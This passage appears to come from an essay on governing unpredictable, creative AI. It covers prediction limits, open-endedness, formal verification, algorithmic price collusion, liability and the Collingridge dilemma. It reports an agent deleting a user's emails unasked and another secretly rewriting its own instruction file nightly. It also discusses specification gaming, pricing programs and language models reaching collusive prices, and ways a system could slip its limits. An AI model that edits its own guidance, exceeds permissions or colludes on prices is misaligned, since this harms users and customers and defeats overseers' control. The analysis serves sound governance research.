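If Fazi is right, a pocket calculator is creative. It also meets part of premise 1, that learning systems find new and valuable things in spaces their makers have not surveyed. A calculator that accepts eight-digit numbers can multiply 10^16 different pairs, and presumably nobody has looked at most of the answers. But everyone knows each answer will be a product of two numbers, and few of the answers would interest anyone. A machine's discoveries are therefore not a concern for governments merely because they come from an unsurveyed space. It also matters how valuable they are and how far they depart from what people have prepared for.

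Fazi could accept this, since she set out to explain what computation is, not to rank machines. But a government that wants to regulate some systems before others has to rank them. Parisi's distinction is more useful here, because an inspector can find out whether a person wrote a rule or a program derived it from data. It would still put the temperature converter in the same category as a system that learned whom to refuse a loan.

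## Why a creative system is hard to predict

People can predict a calculator's answer by doing the sum themselves. A strong chess program can surprise even people who have studied the position for an hour, yet they can be almost sure that it will beat them. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky used a drive to the airport to explain how someone can know the result of a process without knowing its steps. A visitor whose friend is driving them through an unfamiliar city cannot tell which way the car will turn at the next junction, but knows that it will arrive at the airport.

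### Knowing the destination but not the route

The visitor's prediction depends on believing that the friend wants them to catch the flight and can find the way, but neither belief helps the visitor predict which way the friend will turn next.

Yudkowsky also imagined playing chess against Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play at least as well as he does by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still predict that Kasparov will win.

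This differs from the uncertainty that comes from chance. Suppose the weaker player writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, the player is as unsure about the computer's move as about Kasparov's, but should expect to beat the computer. Kasparov makes an odd-looking move because it is better than it looks, while the computer makes one by chance. If the player gives blunders a total probability of 10 per cent on each turn, the computer has about a 98.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^40) of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

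Even a system without intelligence can produce a predictable result through unpredictable steps. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at about 20 degrees, but nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather. Skill makes prediction harder still, even when no information is missing. A weak chess player can see every piece on the board and still not know what move Kasparov will make.

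A regulator often needs to know how a system will achieve a goal, as well as whether it will. If a company asks a capable system to reduce its tax bill, the tax authority can predict that the bill will fall. But the system could do this by claiming a forgotten allowance or by inventing a new loophole, and the authority would respond to these very differently.

People may also be wrong about a system's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, describe a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers might conclude that it wants to solve labyrinths, but if given a pot of red paint, it might start painting the floor instead. They argue that people can learn a trained system's goals only by predicting what it will do in new situations, so knowing its goals cannot replace those predictions. This is a good reason for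 caution, but people also learn their friends' goals from past behaviour, and that evidence can be strong without being conclusive.

### Strategies that nobody has surveyed

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls a system uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can do there. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it will not knock the board over. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable, because a person who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw.

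A system can surprise people without being cleverer than they are, by searching a part of a rich domain that people find hard to handle. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit does, since the search that produced it used no knowledge of electronics.

Uncontainability is "strong" when people would not recognise a strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. They would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the facts that explain why an air conditioner works.

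The attack on HAWK was apparently not of this kind, since its designers withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published the attack. Thompson's circuit comes closer, because he could see the unconnected elements in the design but wrongly thought they did nothing.

A domain can also be larger than it looks, because every computer is part of the physical world. The perfect player of noughts and crosses is containable only if it cannot, for example, use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The radio is less far-fetched than the punch, since the Sussex team's search for an oscillator produced a radio receiver.

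### Attempts to prove that prediction is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
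4. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "its decisions" means every decision the system makes. A person can predict how a superintelligence will play noughts and crosses without being its equal in anything else. Step 3 also leaves out predictions made with a computer. An engineer who ran a copy of the system with the same inputs and the same random numbers would learn what it would do without becoming any smarter.

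Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-chance statistical predictions, and collects examples of what else they might predict. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no system, however clever, will use one to turn lead into gold. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them step by step, and found that some become predictable when described more coarsely.

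He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever rule out completely safe AI, but the proof does not establish this. The prediction about lead and gold holds whatever a superintelligence decides, so nobody needs to know its decision in advance.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety requires predicting only whether a system's results will be acceptable, since predicting every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. They argue that nobody can do even this with certainty for a highly intelligent system. They assume that no such system can know what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method could predict its decisions, the system could apply the method to itself and know its decision in advance, so there can be no such method.

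They concede that a prediction can still be very likely, though not certain, to be right, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. The argument also does not apply when the result does not depend on the decision. For example, a prisoner can be certain of spending the evening in the cell before deciding what to do there.

### What makes a system open-ended

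A chess program that has finished training may surprise people less as they get used to it, but an open-ended system is supposed to keep surprising them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by imagining an observer who sees a system's products one after another and uses them to predict later ones.

Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Let loss(t, T) be the average loss on product number T for an observer who has seen only the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

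- **Novelty**: if the observer stops learning after t products, there is always a harder one to come. For any later product T, there is a still later product T′ for which loss(t, T′) is greater than loss(t, T).
- **Learnability**: the more products the observer has seen, the easier it is to predict any given later one. If t′ comes after t but before T, loss(t′, T) is less than loss(t, T).

The invented losses in this table meet both conditions, because they rise along each row and fall down each column.

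| Products seen so far | Loss on product 4 | Loss on product 5 | Loss on product 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later noise is no harder to predict than earlier noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

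Anyone who argues that open-ended systems must be unpredictable because they produce novelty is partly repeating the definition. The definition also guarantees less unpredictability than it seems to. In the table, an observer who has seen three products has a loss of 1 on the fourth. If the pattern continues, an observer who has seen four has a loss of 1 on the fifth, and so on. Someone who keeps watching can therefore predict each new product as well as the last. The system is certain to become harder to predict only for people who stop watching or try to predict far ahead.

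Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse cannot learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. Even a program that counts up from 1 is open-ended for an observer who always guesses that the last number will come up again. After seeing three numbers, that observer guesses that the tenth will be 3, which is wrong by 7. After seeing six, the observer guesses 6, which is wrong by 4.

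AlphaGo is open-ended for expert players if its products are the successive versions of the program produced in training. Experts could learn from each version and still lose to later ones. Someone who already knew perfect play would never have found these versions novel, and an average player would eventually have stopped learning from them. Every version played only legal moves, so an open-ended system can still stay within limits known in advance.

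An open-ended system also may not explore its whole space. Hughes and colleagues mention a search that found ways to beat programs modelled on AlphaZero. Some of these methods were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Most known open-ended systems eventually run out of novelty. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that try to cross them, will run out once its agents can cross every course it can generate. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues did not count language models as open-ended for anyone able to model their training data, but thought a model might become open-ended if it recombined ideas and something outside it tested the results. AlphaEvolve works roughly like this, but it handles one problem at a time and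 people write the function that scores its results.

If a system's products became too complicated for people to learn from, the system would stop being open-ended for those people. The definition therefore leaves out a worrying case, in which people are also losing the ability to oversee the system.

### When a safety check expires

In *Position*, the conference version of their paper on open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use this definition to argue that nobody can establish the safety of such a system once and for all. Inspectors who have seen the system's first t products estimate the risk of a later one as the harm they expect from it. They accept any product whose risk is no higher than a threshold. The check fails if one future product's risk is below the threshold but a later one's is above it.

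Suppose a system invents cleaning fluids, and the safety threshold is 5 injuries per million users. After 100 designs, inspectors expect design 110 to cause 2 injuries per million users and design 500 to cause 9. Approving the whole series because design 110 looked safe would be a mistake.

This explains how a check can fail, but gives no reason to expect that it will. The novelty condition implies that some later designs will be harder to predict than design 110, but a design can be hard to predict without being harmful. A system that composed stranger and stranger tunes could meet both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions without injuring anyone. Sheth and colleagues give a similar formula for whether products fit human values, and acknowledge that it does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their formula for harm does not follow from those two conditions alone either.

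The argument also needs a premise about how harmful such products usually are. The less inspectors know about a distant product, the closer their estimate of its harm has to be to the average harm of everything the system might produce. That average is close to zero for tunes, so the check may never expire, but it could be far above any reasonable threshold for new viruses, and a check would not stay valid for long.

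The formula also omits a more dangerous kind of failure, in which the inspectors underestimate a design's risk. Both estimates use what the inspectors know on the day of the check, when they can already see that design 500 is too risky. The danger would be greater if they had wrongly expected only 2 injuries per million from design 500 too.

Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. Their examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software condensed the agent's working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. That failure came from lost information more than from creativity. Another agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. This case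 better shows how a check can go out of date, because anyone who inspected the agent before the first night would have seen different instructions.

### Creativity and control

Designers who cannot foresee what a search will produce may still hope to steer it. Ecoffet and colleagues explain why this is hard by distinguishing three levels of objective:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
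- The **explicit incentives** are what the search actually rewards.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can themselves learn.

Specification gaming exploits a gap between what the designer wants and what the system is rewarded for. In an ordinary search, the designer at least tries to reward the goal directly, for example by rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In an open-ended search, such as novelty search, the designer guesses which rewards might eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the conditions but does not design the products.

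Biological evolution illustrates the three levels if we treat it as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentives are to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent. People, the agents it produced, have incentives such as hunger and sexual desire. These helped their ancestors to reproduce, but circumstances have since changed. In rich countries, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and birth control separates sex from reproduction.

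But people have also used their intelligence to pursue justice, friendship and art. A society that maximised reproduction would have eliminated much of this as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may sometimes want agents to move beyond the incentives that shaped them. This is awkward for safety research, much of which tries to keep an agent's goals close to the ones people chose. Human history is also a single case, and other agents might not move in a direction people like.

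Evidence from breeding and ecology is mixed. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". One likely reason is that the fox breeders could inspect every generation and choose which animals bred, whereas nobody could do this with the toads once they were loose.

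Breeders can also tolerate a few bad-tempered foxes, but in other cases a single bad candidate would be a disaster. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a test in which novelty search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without any robot hitting a wall. This is difficult because a search usually identifies bad candidates by trying them. Robert Feldt's search could safely try brakes that would have destroyed an aircraft because it used a simulator. But simulators differ from reality, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to arise when agents move from simulation to reality.

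Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They cite OpenClaw's library of add-ons, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of the software's launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. But this may only show that people were careless, and in mathematics, Lean's fast and reliable proof checks improve all three at once.

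### Limits that do not depend on prediction

The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof that nobody foresaw. People can often limit a system's actions in the same way, without predicting them. Suppose a town council lets a purchasing agent make up to 200 payments a month of up to £50 each. The agent cannot spend more than £10,000 a month, however clever it is and whatever it buys. The council has to trust only the software that enforces the limit, which can be much simpler than the agent.

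Formal proofs can justify trust in a program. Programmers often look for faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. But fuzzing can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. A 64 MB file contains more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible files of that size has over 150 million digits. A proof based on the program's steps can cover all of them, just as we can prove something about every even number without checking each one.

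Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

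*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than anyone will presumably ever read. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why nobody would need to read such proofs. If the model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People can therefore rely on the result without being able to predict, or even follow, how Claude got there.

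EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where fuzzing tests enter the libraries' code. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the test program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or violating a condition its programmers wrote into it.

They do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that these tests never reach. They also assume a simplified model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. That model leaves out some physical properties of a real chip, and Thompson's circuit worked by exploiting properties like these.

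A program can also be useless without ever crashing. An image library that turned every photograph black could be proved never to crash, and so could GenProg's sorting program that always returned an empty list. A proof establishes only the property that somebody specified, and some properties are much harder to define formally than "does not crash". For example, nobody has a formal definition of misleading a borrower, so nobody can prove that a lending system will never do it.

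The libraries are also ordinary software, and the proofs do not make Claude itself more predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could strictly prove the safety of a system that can run any program, as a language model with external memory can. But an operating system also runs whatever programs people give it, and engineers can still prove that it keeps those programs out of one another's memory. They could likewise prove things about the software that surrounds a language model and controls which files, accounts and machines it can use.

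Somebody still has to choose the limits. A list of forbidden actions works only against kinds of harm that people have thought of, so it would fail if the strong reading of premise 2 were true and nobody could name even the kinds of thing a system will find. A list of permitted actions works better because it rules out whatever nobody thought of, but that includes the useful discoveries that were the reason for using a creative system. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. For example, the council's purchasing agent would stay within its limits if it made all 200 payments to the same councillor.

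## Algorithmic regimes, and who answers for what they do

A council that tries out a software purchasing agent for a month is using a tool. If it keeps the agent, lays off its buying staff and makes suppliers deal with the software, the agent has become part of an algorithmic regime. When a regime causes harm, somebody should answer for it, but it can be hard to say who if nobody chose or expected what the software did.

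### What makes a regime

*Algorithmic Regimes*, by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, defines a regime as a more or less stable combination of people, practices and technology that produces regular ways of thinking and acting. The code is only one part. Bubble sort, one of their examples, is a short procedure that compares items in a list and swaps those in the wrong order. The same few lines could sort a shop's invoices or rank applicants for social housing. The housing regime also includes whoever decided to rank the applicants, the applicants' records, the officials who act on the ranking and the applicants affected by it.

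People can depend on a regime that none of them understands, even if its software does not use machine learning. Jarke and colleagues quote the programmer Ellen Ullman, who wrote in 1997 that an old system keeps running after years of changes by different people, though no one person completely understands how.

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithms, and his main concern is whether public decisions are still legitimate if people cannot understand them or take part in them. Algorithmic regimes also exist where nobody governs, as when petrol stations let software set their prices, although drivers can still go elsewhere. The regulation of algorithms, by contrast, means the rules governments make for such software.

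A regime need not involve search. Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for each year in their present job and ten for owning a home, and lends to anyone with at least 16. This formula could determine who gets a loan across a whole region, but anyone who has it can work out that a tenant needs eight years in the same job. A pricing program that learns does search, trying out prices and increasingly using those that bring the most profit. Its owner could read every line of the code and still not know what it will charge in a year.

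### Two programs that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs of this kind compete in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period both firms set a price at the same time, and customers bought from one of them or from neither. If each firm does the best it can against the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. The market's demand formula gives these profits per potential customer:

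| Price of firm A | Price of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Both firms do well at the monopoly price, but either could earn more for one period by undercutting the other. If the other firm responded by cutting its own price, the first could soon lose more than it had gained. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding each other for keeping them and punishing price cuts.

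Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it could be in any of 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 scores in all. Each score estimated the present and future profit from choosing that price, with profit one period later worth 95 per cent as much as profit now. After each choice the program updated one score, which in the main version of the experiment worked like this:

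new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

If the old score was 6, the profit 0.3 and the best score in the new situation 6.2, the new score would be about 6.03.

The programs began by choosing prices at random. They did this less often over time, until each program almost always chose the price with the highest score. Nobody gave them any information about the market or instructions to keep prices high, and they could not send each other messages.

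Most pairs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price. Depending on the settings, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing firms. The figure was 85 per cent in the main version, 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. When the programs had no memory, or gave no weight to future profit, they priced almost competitively, as one would expect if the high prices depended on how a competitor would respond later.

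Calvano and colleagues then forced one program in each settled pair to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, a fall of about 13 per cent. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm whose program was forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

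The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 16 years if prices changed every ten minutes, though prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### High prices without threats

What looks like punishment for a price cut may have another explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched off their learning. A forced price cut produced the familiar response in nearly every pair. But in 960 pairs, a forced price increase also made the other program cut its price, even though a firm benefits when its competitor charges more. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same place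 from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best strategy against each program. A price cut lasting one period was rarely profitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best strategy would have raised a firm's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs never tried the more profitable alternatives.

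Calvano and colleagues argued that the programs were not just drifting back to a resting point, because after a small forced cut both prices fell further before recovering. That is a fair point, but the response to price increases makes it hard to see the fall as a threat meant to deter undercutting. How often undercutting is profitable may also depend on the details of training and measurement. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, neither program could have gained by departing from the prices the pair had settled on.

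The programs kept prices high mainly when paired with the partner they had trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, still with learning switched off, the average fell to 0.13. But when Calvano and colleagues rematched programs and let them keep learning, most of the extra profit returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. A regulator who made firms replace their programs from time to time might therefore lower prices only briefly.

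Programs much simpler than these can also end up with high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for software that estimates demand and then picks the most profitable price, without learning to make threats. The estimate can go wrong if it ignores competitors. Suppose two shops happen to raise their prices in the same week. Because both have become more expensive, few customers leave either one, and both programs underestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

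### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in a similar market and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 version reports the same result for GPT-5.2.

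The wording of the instructions made a surprising difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models wrote more about avoiding price wars under the first version. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with ones that advised against a price war. The model then charged substantially more.

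Competitors will often use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four companies in markets with four firms. When all the firms used the same model, Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT earned none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

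In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and the other firms charged slightly less. DeepSeek and Claude both earned more than Gemini, although Gemini had done most to raise the price. This makes it awkward to assign liability by conduct, because a fine for the firm that led prices upwards would miss the firms that gained most from the increase.

How a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price there. Language models that saw the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When both competing models saw only summaries of their own profits, and every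 25 periods gave a list of prices with a probability for each, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

There is also evidence from real markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites studies in which profit margins rose by 9 to 28 per cent after German petrol stations adopted pricing software, and prices rose by about 10 per cent at large online retailers that used it. Lee notes that where two petrol stations competed locally, margins rose only after both had adopted the software. This fits the simulations but does not show how the software kept prices up, or whether it had learned to.

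### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but it generally lets a firm charge a high price in the expectation that its competitors will do the same. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the American cases about pricing algorithms so far have involved an agreement between people. In one, *Topkins*, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Calvano and colleagues' programs, by contrast, left "no trace whatever of concerted action".

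Recent changes in American law deal mainly with software that competitors share. In August 2025 an appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely because each licensed the same pricing software. That November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit how RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, uses competing landlords' private data. Since January 2026, California has barred firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. None of this applies to two firms that buy different programs, share no private data and let the programs learn on their own.

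Officials have warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". By this standard, a firm must understand how it sets prices. But a manager who charges a high price without any agreement does nothing illegal, so holding a firm responsible for its program as it would be for a manager does not make the price unlawful.

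The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a legal test for strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a search for such strategies could find none even while customers paid nearly the monopoly price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the contrary view that the harm to consumers comes from the prices, whatever rule produces them. But a rule based only on high prices would also catch firms that charge more because of a shortage, and someone would have to work out the competitive price for every product.

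Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which it could never do with a manager. Such a test could show whether the program raises prices when costs and demand have not changed. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the court would also need the data feed and settings the firm had used.

### Harm that nobody expected

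A customer who has paid too much may have no case because there was no agreement. A person injured by a learning system may also have no case, even against a careless maker, if nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm. Scherer illustrated this problem of foreseeability with C-Path, a program that found an unexpected indicator of breast cancer prognosis in the tissue around the tumour.

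If a system keeps learning after it is sold, its behaviour depends partly on experiences that its makers did not control. A court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause (a later event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability), which could leave the victim with nobody to claim from.

C-Path is a weak example of this problem. Its discovery surprised pathologists, but giving a patient the wrong prognosis is the kind of harm one expects from a faulty prognosis program. The mild reading of premise 2, that nobody can predict what in particular a system will find, therefore gives a maker little protection. The maker would need the strong reading, that nobody could have predicted even the kind of harm.

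Even then, the defence gets weaker over time. In 2015, a shop could plausibly have said it never imagined its pricing program would settle on high prices with a competitor's program. That claim became much harder to believe after Calvano and colleagues published their results.

What people can foresee also depends on whether anyone has tested the system. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users cannot be expected to predict how an AI system will go wrong, because it makes mistakes that no person would make. One system learned to recognise photographs of wolves by the snow in the background. The developers could find such faults with enough testing, but they have the least incentive to test, since knowing about a danger can make them responsible for it. In the American case *Tarasoff*, a patient had threatened to kill a particular woman, and the court held that his therapists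 could have a duty to protect her because the danger was foreseeable.

Suppose a fault will cause £5 million of harm unless a company spends £1 million on tests to find it and £500,000 to fix it. If courts treat a fault nobody has discovered as unforeseeable, the company pays £1.5 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't. Courts can reduce the incentive not to test by asking what the company should have known, but to answer that they may need results from tests the company never ran. Rane therefore wants regulators to require testing and publish the results, so that courts can judge developers and users by what each could have known.

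Companies may also argue that the user should have prevented the harm. Tesla made this argument after a fatal crash in Florida involving Autopilot, its driver assistance system. In 2025 the jury accepted part of it, putting about two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla, but still awarded more than $200 million against the company. Rane is therefore only partly right to say that the jury found the argument unconvincing.

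*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined British rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, as well as the European Union's AI Act. It found that regulation, too, normally assumes that the people running an activity can predict and control its risks. An AI agent weakens both assumptions, because the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it.

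Several companies may also have contributed to the agent. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. A third company may have adapted the model for banks. Reed and colleagues suggest that the bank should remain mainly responsible, while regulation also makes the other companies answer for the risks they helped to create. This is sensible, but it does not help much with a risk that none of them knew about.

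### Liability without foresight

Strict liability avoids the problem because it applies whether or not anyone was careless. A person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. If the company with the hidden fault were strictly liable, it would pay £5 million if it didn't test and £1.5 million if it did, so it would have a good reason to test. Scherer proposed strict liability for AI systems that a public agency had not certified, with limited liability for certified ones.

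The European Union has moved part of the way towards this. Its new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. In most cases, though, the maker can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This brings back foreseeability as a defence, but moves the burden of proof to the maker.

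Strict liability works better for injuries than for prices. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not overcharging. A high price is harder to identify as a harm than a broken leg, because it may have an innocent cause. Even if a court knew that a price was too high, it would still have to decide how much of the excess each firm caused, when each program set only its own price, in response to the other's.

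### Systems that repeat the past

Other critics worry that learning systems produce too little that is new. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) argues that nobody can predict complex human behaviour precisely, even in principle, and that systems trained on records of an unjust society reproduce its injustices. People at the margins of society suffer most from this, while the most powerful benefit.

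Predictions can hold people back even if people are hard to predict. A prediction can help make itself true, or prevent anyone from discovering that it was false. For example, an applicant whom a lender turns down never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid the loan.

Suppose police patrol two districts that each have 100 offences a year, and each patrol detects 0.5 per cent of the offences in its district. The police start with 60 patrols in the first district and 40 in the second, so they record 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. A program then divides the next year's patrols in proportion to recorded offences. It sends 60 to the first district and 40 to the second, and the police record 30 and 20 offences again. The records support the program's forecast every year, although both districts have the same number of offences.

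*Soul of a new machine*, an article about learning algorithms in public administration, uses the term "normalization" for a similar process, in which a system's biased results come to confirm that it was right. It adds that getting a system to unlearn something is much harder than getting it to learn. One of its examples is software used in Florida to predict which offenders would commit further crimes. The software wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white defendants.

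The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy uses the term "algorithmic governmentality" for government through profiles of this kind. She fears that it treats people as bundles of data and leaves them little room to explain themselves or act differently from what the data suggest. Political choices can narrow in a similar way. A ministry might ask a model for the best way to meet an immigration target. The model can compare the options, but the comparison will not show whether the ministry should have that target.

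One system can justify both this worry and the worry about unforeseen behaviour. A lender's program might discover that the hour at which people apply helps predict whether they repay, a link nobody had suspected, and still turn down the same neighbourhoods as before. Calvano and colleagues' programs combined novelty and repetition differently. They found high prices by trying many alternatives, then stopped experimenting and kept charging those prices.

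The remedies for the two problems can conflict. To find out whether its program is wrong about the people it rejects, a lender could approve a small share of them at random. Those loans would provide evidence that the old records cannot contain. But some of the borrowers might take on debts they cannot repay, and a regulator who wanted to protect customers from surprises might ban the experiment. The lender would then go on refusing people without learning whether it had a good reason. One compromise is to allow such experiments only with small loans, which would limit the harm to borrowers.

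## Whether to govern early

A regulator can easily end a trial of small loans to people whom a lender would normally refuse. Ending a whole country's automated lending is much harder, although by then the regulator knows far more about its effects. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Kolt, 2024, *Algorithmic Black Swans*), because nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow, expensive and very difficult.

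Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse or correct later, which is different from making detailed rules early. A council could follow this advice by licensing purchasing software for a year and keeping its buying staff, without having to predict what the software will do.

### How a regime becomes hard to change

Suppose the council lays off its buying staff instead. After a few years, the people who knew how to run a tender have other jobs, and suppliers have reorganised their catalogues to suit the software. The contract may let the council leave at a month's notice, but it would then have to build a new buying office from nothing. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof and Ard, who warn that regulation may come too late once a technology's design or use has settled, or once important users have invested in the infrastructure around it. The design often settles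 before anyone outside the company examines it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey which found that AI governance concentrates on deployment and later stages.

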